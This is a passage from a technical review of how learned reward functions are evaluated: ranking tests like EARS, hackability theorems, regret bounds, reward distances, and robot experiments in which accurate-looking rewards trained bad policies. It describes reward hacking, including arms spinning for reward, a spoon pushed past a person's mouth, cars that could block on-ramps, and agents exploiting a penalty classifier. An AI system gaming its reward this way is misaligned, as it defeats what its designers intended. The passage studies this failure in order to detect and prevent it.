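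The second stage learns how much weight to give each feature. EARS draws random totals from the guessed ranges and calls each set of totals an *imagined trajectory*. A person or a language model then says which of two imagined trajectories is better. This is enough to learn from because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, so without discounting the return is

G = w₁ × (total of feature 1) + w₂ × (total of feature 2) + …

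G doesn't depend on the order of events within the run. EARS can't learn to account for anything its features don't measure, no matter how many labels it gets.

Many imagined trajectories could never happen, such as a pandemic with almost no critical cases, no restrictions and an overwhelmed hospital. Someone's preference between two impossible trajectories can still reveal how they weigh one feature against another. It is unknown whether people can make such comparisons sensibly, since all the labels in the experiments came from the true reward or a language model.

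### Choosing which pairs to ask about

EARS generates many pairs of trajectories and picks the pair whose label is most uncertain, given the labels so far. The two trajectories in a pair differ in at most two features to keep the questions simple.

When EARS assumes that labels contain no mistakes, it considers all the weights consistent with every label so far. For each pair of trajectories, it finds the smallest and largest difference in return that these weights allow. If both differences have the same sign, all these weights rank the two trajectories the same way, so asking about the pair is useless. Otherwise, the pair's uncertainty is the largest difference minus the smallest.

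Here is an invented example. Suppose each unit of strictness costs 1 point and each unit of critical illness costs w points, where earlier labels have narrowed w to between 2 and 10. Trajectory A has 10 units of illness and 100 of strictness, and trajectory B has 20 and 50. The difference in return is

G(A) − G(B) = 10w − 50

This is −30 if w is 2 and 50 if w is 10, so the uncertainty is 80. If the answer is A, w must be above 5, and if the answer is B, w must be below 5.

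The rule doesn't always choose the most informative question. Suppose a pair has a difference of 12w − 30, which runs from −6 to 90. Its uncertainty is 96, so the rule would put it first. But A wins that comparison unless w is below 2.5, so the answer will usually rule out very little.

When labels may contain mistakes, EARS instead trains ten small neural networks on the labels and picks the pair on which their predictions vary most.

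### Results against direct prompting

The experiments cover pandemic rules, insulin dosing and self-driving cars on a highway, with two target rewards for each. In the baseline, the same language model, Gemini 3, writes the reward function directly. In the results below, both methods started from a detailed description of the target, which a language model wrote after reading the target's code. The scores are TAC, averaged over three attempts.

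| Task | Target reward | Direct prompting | EARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Few critical cases, loose and stable rules, no tightening when infections are low | −0.14 | 0.32 |
| Pandemic | The same, but with no penalty for tightening when infections are low | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin | Healthy blood sugar, little insulin | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin | Low cost of treatment | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Highway | Speed near a target, safe gaps, smooth driving | 0.17 | 0.20 |
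| Highway | High average speed | 1.00 | 0.97 |

EARS did much better than direct prompting on the first insulin reward and worse only on average speed, a reward simple enough for a language model to write correctly from a description. Neither method came close to the first highway reward. With a vaguer description, like one a careful person might write, EARS scored about 0 on that reward and direct prompting scored 0.27. EARS also uses far more computation. Each label is a majority vote of three queries, so labelling 1,000 pairs takes 3,000 queries.

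In another experiment, the labels came from the true reward. EARS scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the pandemic rewards and 0.74 and 0.71 on the insulin rewards, using 2,000 labels with some random errors. These figures are less independent than they seem. The true reward needs real steps as its input, so it can't score an imagined trajectory. To get labels anyway, the researchers fitted a substitute that ranks feature totals in the same way as the true reward ranks the 500 evaluation runs. Information about the test set therefore reached EARS through the labels. (The experiment with language model labels doesn't have this problem.)

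EARS also needed no more labels than two methods that learned from real trajectories. But those methods trained neural networks on the raw observations, while EARS had a short list of relevant features, so the result doesn't show that imagined trajectories are as informative as real ones. When EARS used raw observations too, it scored at most 0.44 on the four pandemic and insulin rewards. A better comparison would be to learn EARS's weights from real trajectories, using the same features.

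### An evaluation set drawn from training on the true reward

The 500 evaluation runs come from policies saved at different points while training on the true reward. Early policies are bad and later ones are better, so the runs vary widely in quality. But policies trained this way learn to avoid behaviour that the true reward scores badly, including behaviour that a faulty candidate reward would encourage. The runs may therefore not show what an agent trained on that candidate would do.

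In the highway task, for example, cars trained to maximise average speed could block the on-ramps, which keeps other cars off the highway. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) points out this problem. In ordinary traffic, higher speeds go with shorter journeys, so average speed would look like an excellent reward when judged on a set of ordinary runs, even though training on it could lead cars to block the ramps.

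Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found this pattern in versions of all three tasks. For each task, they took an ordinary policy, such as a model of human driving, and checked that an imperfect reward correlated with the true one on that policy's states and actions. When they trained a new policy on the imperfect reward, the correlation broke down and the new policy got less true reward than the ordinary one. The result shows that agreement on ordinary behaviour can disappear with training. It doesn't show that a reward with a TAC of 0.95 will fail, because their correlation compares single steps rather than whole runs, and because 500 runs from many saved policies are more varied than runs from one policy.

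Adding a few exploits to the evaluation set would hardly change a candidate's TAC. Five hundred runs make 124,750 pairs, and each run is in only 499 of them. If a candidate ranks every ordinary pair correctly but puts one disastrous run at the top, its TAC falls from 1 to 0.992. Ten such runs would lower it to about 0.92, still a high score, even though training would push the agent towards those ten runs.

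EARS's two pandemic targets offer an easy way to check whether TAC can detect a fault already known to matter in training. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists a true reward for the pandemic task that penalises politically damaging decisions and an imperfect one without this penalty. These are nearly the same as EARS's first and second targets, respectively. The check would be to score the second target against the first on the 500 runs, but the EARS paper doesn't report this comparison.

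The paper also doesn't report any policies trained on EARS's rewards. It argues that training on these tasks takes a lot of resources, that finding the best policy is impractical, and that a trained policy tests only the behaviour a reward ranks highest. The last point is true, but the highest-ranked behaviour is what a user of the reward would get. The researchers had already trained policies on the true rewards to collect the evaluation runs, so training on the learned rewards was at least possible.

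Hatgis-Kessell, who led the work on EARS, also led work on a method for repairing rewards that takes almost the opposite approach. The method trains a policy on the current reward, collects preferences between that policy's runs and those of a trusted policy, and learns a correction to the reward. It then repeats the process with the corrected reward, so any exploit the policy finds goes into the next set of comparisons. On these benchmarks, the method matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch. It needs new runs in every round, so it isn't an option where runs are dangerous. But all three of EARS's test tasks have simulators, where the same kind of run could test the rewards that EARS produces.

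## What agreement on a set of trajectories guarantees about the trained policy

PROF, EARS and the other methods described so far judge a reward function by how it orders a set of trajectories or policies. How much a good score guarantees about the trained policy depends on what the candidate reward and the true reward agree about. G(τ) is the true return of a trajectory τ, and Ĝ(τ) is its return under the candidate reward. J(π) and Ĵ(π) are the averages of these returns over the trajectories that a policy π produces. The *regret* of a trained policy is J(best policy) − J(trained policy).

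### Agreement about every gamble

Suppose the two rewards agree about every probability distribution over trajectories, including gambles such as a 90% chance of one run and a 10% chance of another. They then have the same optimal policies, and the proof takes two lines:

1. Every policy produces some distribution over trajectories, so the two rewards put all policies in the same order.
2. An optimal policy is one that no other policy outranks, which depends only on the order.

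This condition is very strict. By a standard result of expected utility theory, it holds only if Ĝ = aG + b for some positive a. Agreement about policies is enough for the second line and allows a little more freedom. By a theorem that Skalse and colleagues use in their work on STARC, two rewards rank all policies in an environment alike if and only if they differ by some combination of potential-based shaping, a positive scale factor, and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average. For example, if the agent can't influence a fair coin, adding a bonus of 1,000 for heads and a penalty of 1,000 for tails doesn't change the ranking.

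### Agreement about single runs

Preference labels usually compare single runs, but two rewards can rank every run the same way and still rank policies differently when outcomes are uncertain. Take the self-driving car that can arrive, stay parked or crash. Suppose the true returns are 10, 0 and −100, and the candidate's are 10, 0 and −50. Both rewards put the three outcomes in the same order, so the candidate's ranking accuracy is 100%. But if driving carries a 10% risk of a crash, its expected return is 4 under the candidate, as in the earlier example, and 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1 under the true reward, so only the candidate ranks driving above staying parked.

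Training on the candidate reward produces a car that drives, although the true reward favours staying parked. The regret is only 1, but if the true return of a crash were −1,000, the regret would be 91 and the ranking accuracy would still be perfect.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example to prove that even unlimited, error-free comparisons of returns can fail to identify the best policy. A risky action wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability, and a safe action gives 0. The risky action is better on average. If the win were worth 9 instead, the safe action would be better, but every comparison between two outcomes would have the same result.

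Noisy labels can give some information about the size of the gap between two trajectories, because people disagree more often about close pairs than about distant ones. Ranking accuracy does not take the amount of disagreement into account.

If every action has a predictable result and all runs begin in the same state, the best possible policy repeats the best trajectory, so two rewards that rank all single trajectories alike also agree on the best policy. Gleave and colleagues show how unpredictable actions change this, using two rewards for a small grid. The same route is best under both when the agent always moves as intended, but one reward places a cliff with a penalty of 4 next to that route. If the agent can slip, the best plan under that reward is to accept a penalty of 1 and walk along a safer row.

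### When optimising a candidate cannot do harm

A candidate reward might rank some policies differently from the true reward and still be safe to optimise, for instance if it only ignores unimportant details. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, investigated when this is possible. They call two rewards *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, because switching from one policy to the other would then raise the candidate's return and lower the true return.

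It has been proved that if policies can randomise freely, the only unhackable candidate reward functions are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, and useless ones that give every policy the same value.

The car example shows why. The break-even risk of a crash, at which driving is as good as staying parked, is one in six (16.7%) under the candidate reward and one in 11 (9.1%) under the true reward. At any risk in between, such as 13%, driving scores higher than parking under the candidate (2.2 to 0) but lower under the true reward (−4.3 to 0). The two rewards rank driving and parking the same way at every level of risk only if their break-even points are identical. The general argument similarly compares every policy with mixtures of the best and worst policies. The result still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal, or only those that are nearly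 deterministic.

Some simplifications are safe when the set of policies is finite. In an example from the same paper, a robot decides which of three rooms to clean, so it has eight possible policies.

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Candidate's values | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes |

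In the second row, the candidate ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. In the last row, it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, above cleaning only the kitchen, which is worth 3.

A ranking test on a fixed set of policies effectively checks for hackability within that set. The 2022 theorem shows that passing the test can't rule out hackability among all policies, unless the candidate reward is essentially the true reward.

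However, the definition is too strict to be a useful test. It counts pairs in which the candidate undervalues some excellent behaviour, even though training on the candidate is unlikely to discover that behaviour. Hackability also does not mean that hacking will happen. Skalse and colleagues cite an experimental study in which optimising hand-made proxy rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings.

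Laidlaw and colleagues use a weaker definition of hackability that is closer to what a designer wants to know. They take a candidate reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some reference policy, and call it hackable only if the best policy under the candidate earns less true reward than the reference policy. By this standard, a car that drives slightly too boldly is acceptable if it is still better than the human drivers it replaced.

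### Outside the recorded runs

Agreement on a finite set of trajectories does not limit what the trained policy does outside that set. If a candidate reward function passes a ranking test, adding an enormous reward for a step that appears in none of the recorded trajectories does not change their scores, so the candidate still passes. But if the agent can reach that step, training will push it there.

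Gleave and colleagues built such a reward, called Mirage, for a maze in which an agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one spot on the wrong side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. For each of several rewards, they measured how well the returns of whole runs correlated with the true returns, and converted the correlation into a distance, where 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means the exact opposite. The table shows how the distance depends on the source of the runs.

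| Reward | Distance on random runs | On an expert's runs | On a mixture | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5.2 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.025 | 0.360 | 0.020 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.035 | below 0.00001 | 0.166 | −30.4 |

On the expert's runs, Mirage looks perfect but trains a terrible policy, while the reward learned from preferences looks poor but trains a good one. The expert heads straight for the real goal and never goes near the false goal, and an agent moving at random rarely gets that far. The mixture reveals Mirage's fault because its runs combine the expert's ability to get around the wall with random wandering.

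### A bound on regret

If the recorded runs do include the relevant behaviour, it is possible to put a limit on the regret. Let π* be the best policy and π̂ the trained one, and assume that training succeeded, so that Ĵ(π̂) is at least Ĵ(π*). Then Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂) is zero or negative, and subtracting it can't make the regret smaller:

regret = J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [J(π*) − J(π̂)] − [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)]

The right-hand side is the candidate's average error in the difference in return between a run by the best policy and a run by the trained policy. A designer can't measure this error before training, but can relate it to the error on recorded data.

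Let ε be the average absolute error in the return difference between two trajectories drawn at random from the data. Let the *coverage factor* C(π) be the largest ratio, over all trajectories, of how often π produces a trajectory to how often it appears in the data. For example, if π always produces the same trajectory, and that trajectory makes up 1% of the data, then C(π) is 100.

For each run, take G − Ĝ and subtract its average over the data. What remains has an average size of at most ε on the data, and so of at most C(π) × ε on the runs of a policy π. The right-hand side above is the average of this remainder for the best policy minus its average for the trained policy, which gives

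regret ≤ [C(π*) + C(π̂)] × ε

Suppose the true reward is 10 for opening a drawer and 0 for everything else. A candidate reward function matches it on every trajectory except those in which the arm rattles the cabinet, to which it assigns 100. An agent trained on the candidate rattles the cabinet and earns a true reward of 0 instead of 10.

| Share of the data with rattling | Average error ε | Coverage factor of trained policy | Regret |
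|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 10 | 10 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 1,000 | 10 |
| None | 0 | Infinite | 10 |

A reward's error on the data can fall towards zero while the trained policy remains as bad as possible. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. A sufficiently low error on the data guarantees low regret, but for any fixed error level, some realistic data distributions allow a reward to meet that level and still lead to high regret. They find that similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy.

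The designer may have a rough idea of C(π*), for example from recordings of an expert. But C(π̂) depends on the behavior that training produces, and can change with the starting policy or the learning algorithm. Gleave and colleagues' maze experiments include two rewards that adversarial inverse reinforcement learning had each trained together with a policy. Those policies did well, with true returns of −5.4 and −5.1. New policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards had true returns of −27.3 and −30.7. The rewards were probably reasonable on the steps the original policies took, but wrong on steps the new ones tried.

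The bound also depends on how large the errors are, so a designer can't substitute ranking accuracy for ε. The car's candidate reward had 100% ranking accuracy, but its gap between parking and crashing was still off by 50 points. Measuring ε directly requires true returns, and preference labels only give the order of the trajectories.

### Training that avoids what the data don't cover

One way to remove C(π̂) from the bound is to train *pessimistically*, which means giving a policy credit only for what the data support. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do this with preference labels in two steps:

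1. Keep every reward function that explains the labels almost as well as the best-fitting one.
2. For each policy, find which of these rewards gives it the smallest advantage over a reference policy, such as the one that produced the data. Choose the policy for which this worst-case advantage is largest.

Cabinet-rattling would do badly in the second step if the data didn't include it, because only some of the remaining rewards would value it highly.

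If the true reward is among the reward functions kept, the chosen policy's true advantage over the reference is at least its worst-case advantage. Its worst-case advantage is at least that of π*, because the method chooses the policy with the largest worst-case advantage. The regret is therefore at most the gap between the true and worst-case advantages of π*. This gap is an error in return differences between π* and the reference, so the bound doesn't depend on the chosen policy's coverage factor.

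The chosen policy is also at least as good as the reference policy, because the reference has an advantage of zero over itself under every reward. This rules out hacking relative to that policy under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes the same benefit when the data include numerical rewards. Pessimistic methods can match any single policy that the data cover well, while other methods need data that cover every policy they might return.

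The guarantee can require an enormous amount of data. In Zhan and colleagues' bound, halving the permitted regret takes about four times as many labels. The number also depends on how well the gap between two runs' returns can be estimated from labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raising the range of possible returns from 3 to 10 multiplies the number of labels in the bound by about a million, all else equal. If two runs differed by 10 points, people would pick the better one 99.995% of the time, so it would be hard to tell from their choices whether the gap was 10 or 12.

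Long runs also cause problems because the coverage factor can grow exponentially with their length. Suppose the expert always takes the same one of two actions, while the actions in the data are chosen at random, each half the time. The coverage factor is 2 for a single step, but 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion, for a run of 50 steps. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), single-step coverage of the best policy is enough when the learner can see the reward at each step. Zhan and colleagues prove that it is not enough in general when the learner sees only preferences between whole runs.

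A simpler reward function reduces the problem. The Lunar Lander reward with eight weights can't be wrong about only one run, because an error in any weight also affects how it scores other runs. Data in which all eight terms vary can therefore provide some evidence about runs outside the data. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also obtains a guarantee from single-step coverage, with additional constants for how well the preferences identify differences in return.

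*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) concludes that the coverage coefficient for fixed data sets "probably explodes in realistic scenarios". Its method collects new labels during training instead.

The guarantee depends on pessimism, which is part of the training method, so it doesn't cover a designer who uses a ranking test to pick one piece of reward code and then trains on it in the ordinary way. The exact version of the second step is also computationally hard, and Zhan and colleagues suggest an approximation for practical use.

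### Distances between reward functions

If the true reward is available, a designer can compare it directly with the proposed reward instead of comparing how the two rank trajectories. Rewards with very different numbers can be equivalent, so a good distance measure must ignore differences between equivalent rewards.

Gleave and colleagues' EPIC distance first cancels any potential-based shaping in two reward functions by adjusting each one using its averages over randomly drawn states and actions. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the adjusted rewards over a chosen set of single steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ) ÷ 2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

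They prove that

regret ≤ 16 × K × ‖R‖ × (EPIC distance) ÷ (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward. K is a coverage factor that must hold for the optimal policies of both rewards, so the trained policy's behaviour is again part of the guarantee. With a uniform set of steps, K is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions. For a grid with 25 cells and four actions, that is 2,500. With γ = 0.99, the EPIC distance would then have to be below one in four million to guarantee a regret below ‖R‖.

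The distance is more useful in practice than that figure suggests. When measured on random runs in the maze, it was 0.036 and 0.069 for two learned rewards that produced good policies, and 0.57 and 0.78 for the two adversarial ones, which produced bad policies. It failed on Mirage, where it was misleadingly low at 0.017, because random runs rarely visit the false goal.

EPIC averages over random steps, including impossible ones such as a home robot jumping across a room, for which a neural network may return almost any value. DARD, a distance from *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, uses a model of the environment to draw plausible next states instead. On the robot arm Reacher, a reward learned from numerical scores trained a policy with a return of 82, and one learned from preferences trained a policy with a return of 33. On data from random behaviour, EPIC wrongly placed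 the preference reward slightly closer to the true reward (0.165, against 0.182 for the score reward), while DARD ordered them correctly (0.064 for the preference reward, 0.050 for the score reward). DARD works poorly when neighbouring steps all have nearly the same reward, as they often do on robots with short time steps.

Neither distance ignores bonuses and penalties for chance outcomes the agent can't influence, such as a coin toss. If two rewards share a large term of this kind, their correlation will be close to 1 even if they disagree about everything the agent can influence. STARC fixes this by averaging the reward over the possible results of each action. It also removes shaping and divides what is left by its size before measuring the distance.

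Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. They also prove upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret, both proportional to the distance. A small distance therefore guarantees low regret relative to the range of possible true returns. If the distance is large, relying on the candidate reward would lead to high regret for some pair of policies, though training may never involve that pair.

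| | EPIC | DARD | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores | Shaping, scale | Shaping, scale | Shaping, scale, pure luck |
| Needs a model or samples of the environment's responses | No | Yes | Yes |
| Proven limits on regret | Upper, given coverage | None | Upper and lower |
| Correlation with regret in random environments | 0.778 | 0.782 | 0.856 |

The correlations come from Skalse and colleagues' test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in environments with 32 states and four actions. Their theorems assume a finite number of states and actions. On a robot, the designer has to estimate the distance from samples. When Skalse and colleagues did this for their shaped reward on Reacher, the estimate was far too high.

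The larger obstacle is that judging a candidate with any of the three distances requires the true reward, which Gleave and colleagues admit is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest training reward models with several methods and looking for clusters of similar ones, reasoning that methods that agree are more likely to be correct. That seems weak if all the methods learn from the same labels, because a mistake in the labels could also produce a large cluster. They also suggest building one good reference reward from a large data set and comparing later candidates with it. If the reference is within 0.05 of the true reward and a candidate is within 0.1 of the reference, the candidate is within 0.15 of the true reward.

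### What the labels measure

The mathematics so far assumes that labels follow the true return of the runs being compared, but labels on short clips may not. For example, one clip might show a car speeding towards a wall and end just before the crash, while another shows a car avoiding a wall with only a scrape. A correct reward gives the first clip the higher return, because it penalizes the scrape and the crash happens after the first clip ends. Most people would prefer the second clip, so a ranking test would count this as an error in the reward.

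Knox and colleagues, who give this example, propose that people judge how good the decisions were. Let V(s) be the true return that the best policy can still expect from state s. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

V(first state) − [reward during the clip + V(last state)]

A clip in which every decision was optimal has a regret of 0. The clip of the speeding car has a large regret because V drops sharply as the car nears the wall.

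In a test of the idea, people learned a delivery game in which a van earns or loses money on its way to a destination, then compared short clips. The game was designed so that people could spot bad driving but would find it hard to work out the best route. Excluding people who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The cross-entropy loss in predicting these preferences, where lower is better, was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for return during the clip, and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57% for the choice the person made. Regret is the better theory, but neither predicts individual choices very well.

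If people judge by regret, a ranking test can give different scores to equivalent rewards. For example, adding potential-based shaping to the true reward leaves its optimal policies unchanged. If Φ equals V and there is no discounting, each clip's return under the shaped reward equals its negative regret, so the shaped reward matches error-free labels perfectly. The unshaped reward fails to match them on pairs like the two cars.

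Other models fall between these two. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) assumes that people add the reward so far to their estimate of the reward to come. *SP3O* (2026) assumes that they imagine how the policy in the clip would continue, which doesn't require them to know the best policy.

Scoring a candidate by regret instead would require much of the computation that ranking tests avoid, because calculating V for a candidate means finding the best policy under it. Knox and colleagues reduce this computation by recording what a fixed set of policies does, then estimating V for each candidate from the policy that scores highest under it. The estimate can be too low if none of those policies behaves as the candidate would encourage.

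Comparing complete runs that begin in the same state is simpler. V(first state) is then the same for both and V(last state) is zero, so the two theories give the same answer in a predictable environment. This is a good reason to prefer complete runs to the one- or two-second clips that Christiano and colleagues used.

Comparing complete runs also reveals a fault that comparing clips of equal length misses. In a maze where each step gives a reward of −1, the best plan is to reach the exit quickly. If each step gave +1 instead, the best plan would be never to leave, like the arm that hovers near its goal. Without discounting, that change adds the same amount to every clip of a given length, so it doesn't affect how those clips rank. Knox and colleagues report that learning from such clips failed badly in their experiments until they added a workaround.

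The two theories can still disagree about complete runs because of luck. Suppose one driver takes a reckless shortcut and arrives, while another drives carefully and is hit by another car. Someone who judges outcomes prefers the first run, and someone who judges decisions prefers the second. Labels based on decisions will sometimes contradict the true returns, but they contain information about risk that comparisons of outcomes lack. In the example with the risky and safe actions, people who judged decisions would prefer the risky action if a win was worth 11, even when it lost, and the safe action if a win was worth only 9.

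Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their instructions and the interface. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explores this by trying to get people to judge by the model that the learning algorithm assumes. For a ranking test that scores runs by return, that would mean asking people which run turned out better and including explicit gambles among the comparisons to cover risk.

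## Reacher, Feeding and Itch Scratching: accurate rewards that trained bad policies

Gleave and colleagues designed Mirage, the maze reward with a false goal, to look perfect on an expert's runs. A reward learned from preferences can have the same kind of fault by accident. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022; published at ICLR 2023) demonstrated this early and clearly with simulated robots.

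Tien and colleagues used three main tasks. In Reacher, an arm with two joints must bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot must bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it must scratch a spot on a person's arm. Each task has a known true reward, so they could label pairs without mistakes and measure how good the trained policies really were.

1. Train an expert policy on the true reward.
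2. Record 324 runs of the expert, replacing between none and all of its actions with random ones, in steps of 20%.
3. Label all 52,326 possible pairs of runs by their true returns.
4. Fit a small neural network to the labels with the Bradley-Terry model.
5. Measure its ranking accuracy on 1,770 pairs from 60 new runs.
6. Train a policy on the network's rewards for a million steps and measure its success rate.

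| Task | Ranking accuracy on new pairs | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

The test pairs were new, but they came from the same source as the training pairs, and most of them were probably easy. If the 60 runs were spread evenly over the six noise levels, 85% of the pairs compared runs with different amounts of noise. More noise usually makes a run worse, so any quantity that falls as the noise rises would rank most of these pairs correctly.

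### Ruling out bad luck in training

A success rate of 0.1 could also mean that the reward was fine and the training failed. To check, Tien and colleagues calculated the learned return of the policy trained on the learned reward and of the policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | Learned return of its own policy | Learned return of the good policy | True return of its own policy | True return of the good policy |
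|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 45.0 | 3.4 | −42.7 | −5.6 |
| Feeding | 277.2 | 124.0 | −27.4 | 128.9 |
| Itch Scratching | 16.6 | 10.3 | −47.2 | 248.4 |

On all three tasks, the learned reward ranks the bad policy above the good one. Training found behaviour with a high learned return, and the learned reward would not have led a stronger algorithm to the good policy.

The same check gave a different result for HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot. With the largest data set, the learned reward gave the good policy 816 and the policy trained on that reward only 191, so the policy training had failed. Without this check, one might have concluded from the trained policy's poor true return (1,237, against 3,447 for the good policy) that this reward was bad too. Tien and colleagues think HalfCheetah is easier because its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one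 of the network's inputs.

More labels didn't reliably improve the trained policies. In Reacher, going from 780 labeled pairs to 52,326 raised the reward's accuracy from 0.939 to 0.966, but the policy's true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. Success in Itch Scratching stayed close to zero at every dataset size. Success improved steadily only in Feeding, from 0.057 to 0.603.

### Spinning, overshooting and circling

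In Reacher, the trained arm folds up and spins very fast. The true reward depends only on the fingertip's distance from the target and the effort used, but the network's inputs also included each joint's speed. High speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the recordings, so the network gave speed a small positive weight.

An invented example shows how a small weight can do so much damage. Suppose the learned reward at each step is

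−10 × distance + 0.05 × speed

If recorded distances range from 0 to 0.3 and recorded speeds from 0 to 10, the distance term varies by 3 points and the speed term by only 0.5, so the speed term rarely changes which of two runs scores higher. But an arm that spins at a speed of 100 gains 5 points per step, more than it can lose by being far from the target.

The fault in Feeding involves a feature that does matter. In nearly all the recorded runs, the spoon approaches the mouth from the front, so moving it forwards brings it closer. The network learned to reward the forward movement itself. In the illustration below, the position is negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it.

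| Spoon's position | True reward for position | Learned reward for position |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front | −30 | −30 |
| 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | −20 | +20 |

The two rewards are identical in every state the recordings cover, and they rank any pair of runs that stay in front of the face the same way. But a policy trained on the learned reward pushes the spoon past the mouth and towards the back of the person's head.

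The Itch Scratching network made the same mistake with the distance to the itch. It also rewarded particular movements of the last two joints, and the trained robot turns the end of its arm in circles while keeping the tool near the itch.

### What made the rewards worse

*Distractors* are features that the true reward ignores, such as joint speed in Reacher. Removing them from the network's inputs greatly improved the Reacher policy, and the improvement grew almost in proportion to the number removed. Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding, where the misleading feature was the spoon's position, which the reward needs.

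Larger networks were not a dependable solution either. Only Feeding with the largest data set improved steadily as the network grew.

In one test, simulated labellers sampled their choices from the Bradley-Terry model, which made just under 3% of the labels wrong. The reward models' test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the resulting policies were far worse. Some reward models with a validation accuracy of 0.995 produced worse policies than models with 0.985 that had been trained on less data.

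Missing information caused a different problem. When the reward network for Feeding had no data on where the food was, the policy trained on its reward brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4% of the time. With that data, the success rate was 97%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without any data on the food, so only the reward function needed it. The 97% is much higher than the 60% in the main experiment, so the figures for Feeding depend heavily on the set-up.

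A network can fail to combine the information it has. In Itch Scratching, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the right area, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The network didn't learn this rule, even though it had all the necessary measurements. Adding an input indicating whether a scratch had just happened greatly improved the policy.

Tien and colleagues also measured the EPIC distance (0 means equivalent) between the learned and true rewards, once on the data used to learn the reward and once on the data from policy training.

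| Learned reward | Distance on the labelled runs | Distance during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| With data on the food | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Without data on the food | 0.684 | 0.699 |

The noisy labels and the larger network brought the reward closer to the true one on the labelled runs but further from it during training. The differences for noisy labels are small, but their opposite directions are what one would expect if the network had used the wrong features to fit the labelled runs more closely. The reward that left out the food, by contrast, was already far from the true one on the labelled runs, so a careful test there could have caught the fault.

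### How far the policies moved from the recordings

One sixth of the noise settings left the expert's actions unchanged, so the recordings probably covered good behaviour well. But they didn't cover what the trained policies did, and the regret bound in the last section depends on how well the recordings cover both.

To measure the gap, Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish recorded steps from the trained policy's steps, and used it to estimate the *KL divergence*, a measure of how different two distributions are. For the Feeding reward, the divergence was 45.7 without data on the food and 4.7 with it. For Itch Scratching, it was 15.6 without the extra scratching input and 8.6 with it.

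But the worse reward didn't always produce the larger shift. In Reacher with the largest data set, the divergence was 6.7 with noisy labels and 7.4 with perfect ones. So a small shift doesn't prove that the reward is sound, even if a large one is a reason to inspect the policy.

Tien and colleagues penalised the policy for leaving the recorded data by subtracting the classifier's estimate from the reward. They tried four penalty strengths, and the results got worse. They suggest that the agent learned to exploit the classifier as well. This is evidence against using one fixed classifier, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of penalty.

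### The same gap with human labels

The labels in that experiment came from the true reward. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) found a similar gap with labels from people and without reinforcement learning. Their robot starts from a policy that imitates demonstrations. At each moment, a planner tries out 256 noisy variations of that policy's plan in a simulator, scores them with a reward model and executes a weighted average of them. A temperature setting controls how strongly the average favours the highest-scoring plans.

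For a drawer-opening task, one of the two authors labelled 300 pairs of clips without knowing their true returns. Of the labels other than "can't tell", 97.6% matched the true ranking. The robot opened the drawer in all 20 runs with the weakest search but never with much stronger search, although the imitating policy alone had opened it ten times out of ten. Across the experiments, the reward models' accuracy on held-out labels ranged from 0.75 to 0.97.

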